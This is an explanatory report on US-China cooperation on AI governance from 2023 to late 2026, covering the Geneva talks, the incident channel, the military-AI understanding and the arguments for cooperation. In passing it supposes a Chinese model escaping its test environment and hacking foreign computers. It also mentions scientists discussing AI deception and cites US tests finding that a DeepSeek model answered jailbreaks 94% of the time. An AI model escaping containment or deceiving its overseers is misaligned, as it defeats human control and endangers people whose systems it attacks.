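# US-China Cooperation on AI Governance and the Comparison with Space Cooperation

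## What does US-China cooperation on AI mean?

US-China cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) covers the talks, agreements and shared research through which the United States and China deal with AI together while competing to lead in it. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 they set up a new dialogue and agreed to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. People in both countries argue that the two should work together for the world's benefit because they lead the world in AI. China's president, Xi Jinping, made this argument at the White House on 24 September 2026, saying that the two countries have "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", according to *Full text* (2026), the English version from China's state news agency, Xinhua. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach,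 2025) gives a different reason for cooperation, which is that neither country can fully deal with AI's risks by itself.

Advocates often cite space as a precedent. In 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, in the mission known as Apollo-Soyuz, and the United States and Russia later built the International Space Station (ISS) with European, Japanese and Canadian partners. The comparison appeals to advocates because rockets, like AI, have both military and scientific uses, and because the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals at the time of Apollo-Soyuz. Werbach lists other Cold War precedents, in which the two superpowers worked to prevent accidental nuclear escalation, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit chemical and biological ones. Those were mostly agreements to refrain from something. Space attracts people who want cooperation on AI to go beyond prohibitions,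 because it is the case in which rivals built something together.

### The two industries at the end of 2026

The United States and China do lead the world in AI, though not equally. Every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) from 2023 to mid-2026 was American, according to the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. A more recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is shorter. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download and run, 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December. The lag is longer in hacking skills, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Stanford University's AI Index put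 the performance gap at 2.7%, as The Next Web reported in April in *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures conflict less than they seem to, since a few per cent on a test can take months to make up. The gap in private AI investment is far larger. The same index counted $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though this leaves out state funding. American organisations produced 50 notable models to China's 30, but China had 41% of the top papers (Caixin Global, 2026) and almost 70% of the world's AI patent filings. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of Chinese challengers.

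The American government influences this balance mainly through export controls on chips. Export controls require a licence to sell or supply listed technology abroad, and here they apply mainly to advanced AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the best chip Chinese buyers could license in November 2026 was the H200, from the second tier of the American chipmaker Nvidia's range. Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build up their own chip industry, which Bessent thought was "probably many years behind". Chinese companies could still avoid the controls on physical chips by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this three days before the two presidents met in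 Shenzhen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that such pressure could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Most proposals for cooperation concern AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) includes in its definition the purpose of guiding AI towards the most benefit and the least risk. Governments can agree on that purpose but disagree about what counts as a benefit. The US and China also use different tools. NIST, the US standards institute, published a voluntary risk framework in 2023. Chinese law, as Werbach notes, requires companies to register their algorithms with the state, and a regulator supervises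 assessments of chatbots before licensing them.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 2 talks are between experts who do not represent their governments, and Track 1.5 talks mix officials with experts. The AI dialogue of 2026 is Track 1. The longest-running Track 2 channel on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, by Yaqi Li's count in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

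People who argue over "cooperation" may mean anything from a telephone hotline to a shared laboratory. This section distinguishes four kinds by what the parties commit to, which matters more than who talks. The list runs from the least demanding to the most.

1. Communication: each side tells the other what has happened and stays free to act as it likes. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is an example.
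2. Exchange of safety knowledge: each side shows the other how it finds and reduces dangers in its models. Bessent expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", in the words of the Reuters story *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
3. Agreed limits: each side promises to do, or not to do, certain things with its own AI. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.
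4. Joint projects: the two sides pool people, money or equipment to make something together. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts have written a bilingual glossary of AI terms; a joint laboratory would be the same idea at full size.

Even communication carries some risk, since a government that reports an accident admits to having had one. Communication also requires agreed terms. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the White House announced the incident channel, nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Exchanging safety knowledge is riskier, because a good test for a dangerous ability can also help a rival measure and improve that ability.

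Agreed limits raise a new problem, verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping the agreement. A government can judge a warning on its merits, but if it gives something up in return for a promise, it needs to know whether the other side has kept that promise. With AI this can be very hard to see. For example, a missile strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a program approved it. Werbach adds that many of the most dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, have military or intelligence value, and doubts that either country would give them up.

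Joint projects require the most from governments, because each partner comes to rely on the other's work and may pass on skills to the other. This ranking compares the strongest form of each kind of cooperation, so individual cases can differ. For example, a vague limit that nobody can check requires less of a government than a thorough exchange of test results.

How much a government will give up to cooperate also depends on whether it cares about relative gains, meaning how much it benefits compared with its rival, or only about its own benefit. Suppose an exchange of testing methods were worth three points to the United States and five to China. Both would be better off, but an American official who cared only about relative gains would still refuse, because China would gain two points on the United States.

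That official's calculation makes most sense if AI is a race that one country can win outright. Werbach finds this view in the second Trump administration, which titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", whereas the Biden administration saw a race that a country could lead but never finally win. China's leaders appear to think more like the Biden administration. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people in every area, and want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services. Xi told the White House audience that the competition should be one of "catching up with one another" and compared the alternative to a wrestling match. This view suits China because it is behind. Countries that care about their relative position can still negotiate. Bessent called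 it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead and credited that lead with getting China to talk (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

### Who acts on each side

The White House sets the US position and the president meets Xi, but the Treasury has run the talks because the AI talks of 2026 came through the trade channel. The first official dialogue on AI, which Camp and Bachman describe, took place two years earlier. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade for China, led the September round, which CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) covered. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed that month's AI dialogue under the two countries' existing mechanism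 for economic and trade consultation.

The US Commerce Department has an awkward double role. It administers the export controls that restrict China's access to chips, and it employs many of the people who would have safety knowledge to exchange, because it houses NIST and the government's centre for testing advanced models. In November Bessent played down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Congress has no seat at the talks, but it writes the laws and controls the money. It has used that power to limit cooperation in space through the Wolf Amendment, a funding rule that has barred NASA from most bilateral work with China since 2011. The mood around Congress on AI is also wary. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, opens with two countries "locked in a contest over artificial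 intelligence".

In Beijing, the top leadership decides, He Lifeng negotiates with Bessent, and the commerce ministry handles the trade mechanism. The foreign ministry looks beyond the bilateral talks. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China wants the United Nations to remain the main channel. The two governments also use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and said both sides had agreed on the term, but the Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls them the "AI Dialogue".

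Companies in both countries build the frontier models, so any limit on those models would have to bind firms that are not parties to the talks. Universities and research institutes supply most of the experts for Track 2, and the Chinese institutions are closer to the state than their American counterparts. The China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which brings together universities and institutes, includes two agencies with direct government ties. Li writes in China Focus that this closeness gives Chinese researchers more influence on their own government's policy, but that their Western partners cannot always tell an independent view from an official one.

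### Policy cooperation and research cooperation

Li distinguishes policy cooperation, in which governments coordinate rules, standards or enforcement, from research cooperation, in which experts jointly produce technical knowledge, risk assessments and a common vocabulary. During 2025 the two kinds of cooperation moved in opposite directions. In January Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety. In February the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In September Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI before the UN Security Council.

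Researchers continued to cooperate. Chinese institutes launched their safety network in the same week as the Paris refusal. In July, leading scientists from both countries met in Shanghai to discuss deception by AI systems, as part of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Around the same time, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how their countries regulate frontier models.

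Li's explanation starts with the fact that private foundations fund much of this work, which needs no treaty or minister's approval. Cooperation on climate change, by contrast, depended on presidents and their envoys, so it shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. The subject also makes cooperation easier, because a model built in San Francisco that behaves in ways its developers did not intend can harm users in Shanghai, and an American laboratory loses little when a Chinese one learns to recognise the same fault. AI risk also has no established scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so informal networks fill the gap left by governments.

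The meetings and joint documents cited here show that contact survived, but not that it had any influence. Li concedes that there is no mechanism for incorporating the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary's definitions into NIST's standards, and that the Americans who attend these dialogues seldom mix with the people who brief Congress on China.

Conversely, two presidents can quickly agree on an incident channel while suspicion at home and conditions on grants keep their countries' scientists apart. Li urged Congress not to make research funding depend on avoiding Chinese partners. Policy can also change faster than observers expect. Li wrote that no bilateral framework on AI had followed the leaders' meeting of October 2025 and that none might follow under Trump, but one was in place by the end of September 2026.

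## How did AI get onto the US-China agenda, and what has been agreed?

The framework of September 2026 was a second attempt. The first began on 15 November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi met outside San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. Two weeks earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, accepting that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. The presidents did not set a date or agenda or choose delegations, and their officials took six months to arrange a meeting.

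### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology specialists led the American team: Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, a specialist on the United States who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, which also included officials from several other ministries.

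Each side brought a complaint that the other did not want to discuss. Before the Geneva meeting, the White House said that it wanted to exchange views on technical risks and would not negotiate over its export controls. At the meeting, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The governments then published separate accounts and no joint statement. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes Geneva in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* as a "setting up the table" meeting that produced no substantive agreement.

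A second round was planned but never happened. Geopolitechs reported that a visit to Beijing by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in August 2024 led to an agreement to hold one. Neither government publicly explained why it was dropped, but the circumstances suggest two reasons. The American election was less than three months away, so Chinese officials had little to gain from settling an agenda with people who might soon leave office. The dispute over chips had also worsened, and Washington tightened its export controls again that December.

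On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the agreement to the Geneva talks. That may overstate their role, since the United States, Britain and France had made the same pledge in 2022 and American officials had since pressed China and Russia to match it.

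The Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that inform that decision. A president who ordered a strike because software wrongly reported incoming missiles would still be keeping the promise. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, proposed bringing Britain, France and Russia into the agreement and adding detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications was unrealistic and wanted the two countries to agree on red lines instead. The statement also has no verification. This matters less than it would in other agreements because neither leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, which also means that neither gave up much by making the promise.

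### The gap of 2025

The two governments held no official talks on AI in 2025. The Trump administration was dismantling Biden's AI policy, and the two countries spent the spring raising tariffs on each other to well over 100%. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated a truce over five rounds of talks in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. The talks were not about AI safety, but they gave the two countries a pair of negotiators who knew each other, had their presidents' trust and met every few months. This was the channel that worked when Washington later wanted to discuss AI.

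Trump and Xi confirmed the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI, along with infectious disease and telecoms fraud, as a field with good prospects for cooperation, but no talks followed. Meanwhile, Beijing focused on wider forums. In July it had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai.

Chinese experts again called for official talks in early 2026. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for the Track 1 dialogue to resume, according to aisafetychina. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Advances in AI models probably changed minds too. Before the May summit, Geopolitechs asked whether Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, was restarting the dialogue. An essay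 from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of how fast the risks were growing.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. AI was a secondary topic. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Xi mainly wanted to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The leaders adopted a slogan for the whole relationship, worded as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" at the top of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Chinese writers quickly began discussing AI under that slogan.

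Bessent announced the AI talks, ranking the planned discussions on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. Beijing confirmed the talks on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in response to a reporter's question that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, in *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, presented Guo's statement as confirmation of Bessent's earlier one.

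The two men described the aim of the talks differently, however. Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminal hackers. The two governments could plausibly agree on this narrow security aim, since neither wants such groups to have the models. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, for the common welfare of the world. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had taken a position in between, calling for a "race to the top" on safety and advising both countries to check the brakes before setting off.

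Independent Chinese experts whose views aisafetychina collected asked for less than Guo's language implied. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and wanted to work on narrow problems. Xiao proposed exchanges on how to test models, exercises based on hypothetical emergencies, a common vocabulary, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Such communication was needed because one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, Xiao argued. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed incident reporting and early warning among the subjects that suited both sides, provided China did not have to accept assessment rules written by the United States alone.

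Specialists outside government were cautious about the outcome. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina forum, described the new channels as promising but uncertain. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, and whether later meetings that year would confirm and extend it.

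Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest, but on 21 July Reuters reported that the two sides planned to meet in September, before Xi's visit, and had not yet set dates (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda. It also reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just signed with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South.

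### The first dialogue and the Washington summit, September 2026

The first AI talks of Trump's presidency took place inside a trade negotiation. Bessent and He met in New York for their eighth round of economic consultations on the weekend before the summit. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, He Yadong, said that the two men, as their countries' leads, had held the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. The fullest version of the remark is in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. The spokesperson said the round also covered tariff cuts, a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment and the extension of the Kuala Lumpur truce.

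Bessent pushed for the incident channel over the weekend. The US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

By then, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and several heads of those companies were calling for tighter rules or a slower pace. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state media called them fearmongering meant to help the United States. Beijing softened its tone before the summit, and at the White House on 24 September Xi proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and guard together against misuse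 of AI.

The White House published its results late on Friday 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, the next day. The sentences on AI are the two countries' most important official text on the subject so far, and they are short enough to compare phrase by phrase.

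| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
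| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | no such statement |

The two versions match so closely that officials probably worked from a shared draft. The biggest difference in wording comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had told the UN General Assembly that month that the technology was now "super intelligence".

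Using two names for AI could cause confusion. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything, whereas Trump uses it for AI in general. An official who took "SI incident" in the technical sense might conclude that an ordinary model's failure did not call for a warning. The Chinese wording avoids this ambiguity, and Trump uses the two terms for the same thing, so both governments almost certainly intend the broad meaning. They could confirm this by adding a one-sentence definition to a shared document.

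The difference over dates is smaller. "In November" commits the governments to that month, while "by November" allows an earlier meeting and, read strictly, requires one before November begins. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) described what was due in November as the next "round", which suggests that Beijing expected a proper session of talks.

AI was seventh of the eight outcomes on the Chinese list, between joint drug investigations and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Separately from those outcomes, the Chinese text records that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum could one day matter for AI, but the text does not connect it to AI or to the incident channel.

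The Manila Times story *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) found more pomp than substance in the summit as a whole, and CBS News reported that it produced no major breakthroughs in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The analysts CBS cited still valued the working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

American officials also quickly limited the dialogue's scope. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The White House had agreed to talk about risks even though its president doubted the value of rules to reduce them. The two governments can still exchange information despite that contradiction, but negotiating limits on either country's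 models would be much harder.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in New York that the meeting would advance the AI dialogue, and that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models and ways of keeping human judgment in command, according to the Reuters story *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

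Trump and Xi talked for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that covered farm exports, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, with chips as the main source of friction. On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

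A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, which AsiaOne carried, he said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises differ in scope. The first covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, down to a drone choosing its route, while the others cover only major operations, and Bessent did not define "major". A swarm of drones that picked its own targets in a small border clash would break the first version but might comply with the others. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the standard that Biden and Xi set for nuclear weapons. A junior officer who approves a hundred targets a minute from a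 list is involved in each strike but hardly controls it. Still, if the governments were serious about any of these versions, they went well beyond Lima, because conventional forces use AI far more than nuclear command does.

The official Chinese account does not confirm the understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the only statement on AI is Xi's call for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention weapons or military decisions. Elsewhere it records a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so it distinguishes between what Xi proposed and what both sides accepted.

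Xi's general statement is compatible with what Bessent described, and a president who wants all AI under human control presumably wants this for military AI too. The discrepancy may only reflect the difference between a private conversation and an officially cleared text. But when Biden and Xi agreed on nuclear weapons, both governments published the commitment. After Shenzhen, the only account came from Bessent, an American cabinet member whose department does not run the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The agreement is best treated as a reported oral understanding until Beijing confirms it or one of the militaries issues an order based on it.

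It is even less clear what happened to the November round. By early December, neither government had publicly reported a separate session of the AI dialogue. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced the Board of Trade's 13 November video meeting and said that a working group on agriculture would follow soon. Officials may have met on AI without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the "next exchange". Bessent's statement that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue fits the second possibility. If that is what happened, a few minutes between the presidents replaced the specialist discussion of model testing that he had promised.

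Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their main unfinished business there is to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens when the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI would have to come in the presidents' own meeting. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

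### What is on paper and what is missing

Both governments have published matching texts for two commitments, the nuclear statement of 2024 and the pair of sentences from September 2026 in which they created the AI dialogue and promised an incident channel. Neither commitment is a treaty, and neither includes a penalty for ignoring it. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding comes from Bessent's interview, and the Reuters report of that interview mentions "other safeguards" without giving further detail. Bessent said in a speech that the United States expects the two countries to exchange testing methods, but the September texts mention only an exchange of views.

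The incident channel has the largest gap between what was promised and what has been specified. The governments agreed "to establish" it, and Bessent was still describing it in those terms on 10 November. The public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold for using it was unclear in September and remained so in mid-November.

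It is just as uncertain whether either side has a duty to warn the other. Bessent said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models, which is not the same as having to send one. For example, a Chinese company's model might escape its test environment and begin breaking into foreign computers. If Beijing stayed silent, Washington could complain of a breach only if warnings were mandatory. Neither text has a deadline for warnings, a rule on keeping their contents secret, or a promise that the government receiving a warning will not use it to impose sanctions. Officials may be working on all of this in private, and they could fill most of the gaps without another summit.

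### AI inside a trade channel

Putting the AI talks under Bessent and He brought the issue close to the two presidents. The officials who met in Geneva in 2024 were several levels below their leaders, and their meeting took place six months after the San Francisco summit. In September 2026, the Americans pressed for an alert system one weekend, and both presidents had endorsed an incident channel by the end of the following weekend. Bessent and He also have a reason to keep meeting, because the tariff truce needs regular renewal. An AI dialogue with its own staff and calendar could easily have lapsed, as the Geneva one did.

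The same arrangement may leave the talks short of people who understand the technology. To decide what counts as a dangerous incident, someone must be able to tell a model that has bypassed its safeguards from one that has crashed. Bessent and He are the only participants the commerce ministry named for the New York dialogue. Specialists may have supported them, but neither government has announced a technical working group. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the most useful thing the dialogue could do is build lasting ties between technical experts in the two governments' main agencies, through frequent contact and regular meetings. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a more ambitious mechanism to manage crises and define red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Brookings considers that too much to expect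 from the next phase, but either aim would require technical specialists.

Brookings also warns against treating the exchange as a negotiation in which each side trades concessions. Trade talks work that way, and a negotiator who wants lower tariffs looks for things to withhold, such as a safety exchange that the other side values. China has used security talks like this before, suspending arms control discussions with the United States in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Washington could also offer China better access to chips in return for promises on safety.

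The dialogue held up fairly well in its first test, in autumn 2026. Despite the new American limits on rented computing power, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for more coordination on AI safety. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". But both presidents wanted the truce to last, so this one episode is weak evidence of how the talks would fare if the truce collapsed.

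A more ordinary danger is that the two governments will neglect AI. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to show results and build trust. This approach is sensible for the relationship as a whole, but on a crowded agenda it leaves AI until last.

Military AI is the topic least suited to the trade channel, because neither Bessent nor He has authority over the armed forces. Defence officials would have to carry out any promise about military use. The September outcomes gave those officials a separate task, the memorandum on crisis communication, which would be a natural place to record what Trump and Xi agreed about human involvement. For other AI issues, the dialogue could follow the example of the Board of Trade, which is setting up a working group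 on agriculture. Officials who know the subject can settle the details there and refer only what they cannot resolve to Bessent and He. A similar group for AI could be drawn from the agencies that test models.

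## Why might cooperation benefit both countries and the world?

The AI dialogue will last only if both governments believe they gain from it. Advocates give five main reasons to think they would. First, people can misuse a model made in one country to do harm in the other. Second, both governments would suffer if terrorists or criminals obtained the most powerful models. Third, a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. Fourth, in a race, developers gain an advantage by neglecting safety. Fifth, AI could do more for science and for poorer countries if the two leading developers shared their work. Some of these reasons support joint action, while others mainly support each government supervising its own companies.

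### Who speaks for whom

China's government has argued for cooperation. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors on 23 October 2026 that the two countries should guard against risks and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In a Newsweek interview before the May summit, *China Ambassador Talks Trump Visit, Iran War and ‘Chinamaxxing’* (O'Connor, 2026), Ambassador Xie Feng said that the world did not want an "Iron Curtain" in AI and that he hoped AI would become a new frontier for cooperation. The Communist Party's newspaper also used the phrase "new frontier" in the title of a June commentary, *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (People's Daily, 2026).

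American officials endorse narrower cooperation. Bessent wants to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and prevent misunderstandings, but he does not want to write global rules with China. American researchers, former officials and a few politicians argue for broader cooperation. The best known is Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, who broke with a bipartisan view of AI as a race against China, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

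On 29 April 2026 Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined online, Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. About two weeks later Bessent announced the AI talks with Beijing. The talks are compatible with his objection, since a government can discuss terrorists with a rival without letting it help write the rules.

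The Chinese scholars' ties to the government are harder to characterise. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng is a member, so both advise the state, but they spoke on the panel as academics. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, is the founding chair of the Tsinghua University centre where Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao work. None of the five speaks for the government, though their arguments are usually close to its public position.

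### Harm that crosses borders

Someone could use AI to engineer a pathogen or shut down a hospital network from almost anywhere. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) conclude that neither country benefits from a race in which a model from either one could cause a catastrophe. Their evidence mostly concerns Chinese models. They cite US government tests of R1-0528, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2025. It accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. It also gave harmful responses 94% of the time when tested with standard jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safety controls, compared with 8% for similar American models.

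On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026) warns in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that instability created in one country can quickly spread through the international system. Answering questions on Capitol Hill, Xue, who heads Tsinghua's I-AIIG, said, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe" (I-AIIG, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges*, 2026).

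The DeepSeek figures show that Americans depend on how carefully Chinese companies build their models. That doesn't mean they need an agreement with China, since Beijing has its own reasons to make those models safer. A criminal can use a poorly guarded Chinese model to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) builds an approach called "AI safety in parallel" on this overlap in interests. The most important decisions would be domestic, with each government reducing the dangers of its own AI for its own security, regardless of what the other did.

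Sheehan wants the two countries to talk because each knows things the other could use. Americans have studied the safety of frontier models for longer, while Chinese regulators have spent four years making companies register and test their models. Sheehan thinks the United States would want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Knight and Singer offer a precedent from the Cold War, when American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technologies to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These technologies made Americans safer too, because they kept rogue Soviet officers from launching missiles.

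Another precedent fits Sheehan's approach better than Knight and Singer's, though they treat it as evidence of what alignment on risk can achieve. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of twin babies, hoping to protect them from HIV. China's government first hailed the work, then punished him after an outcry from scientists around the world. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that parents pass to their children, and set up a national ethics committee. Foreign pressure clearly helped, but China changed its own law without a bilateral agreement.

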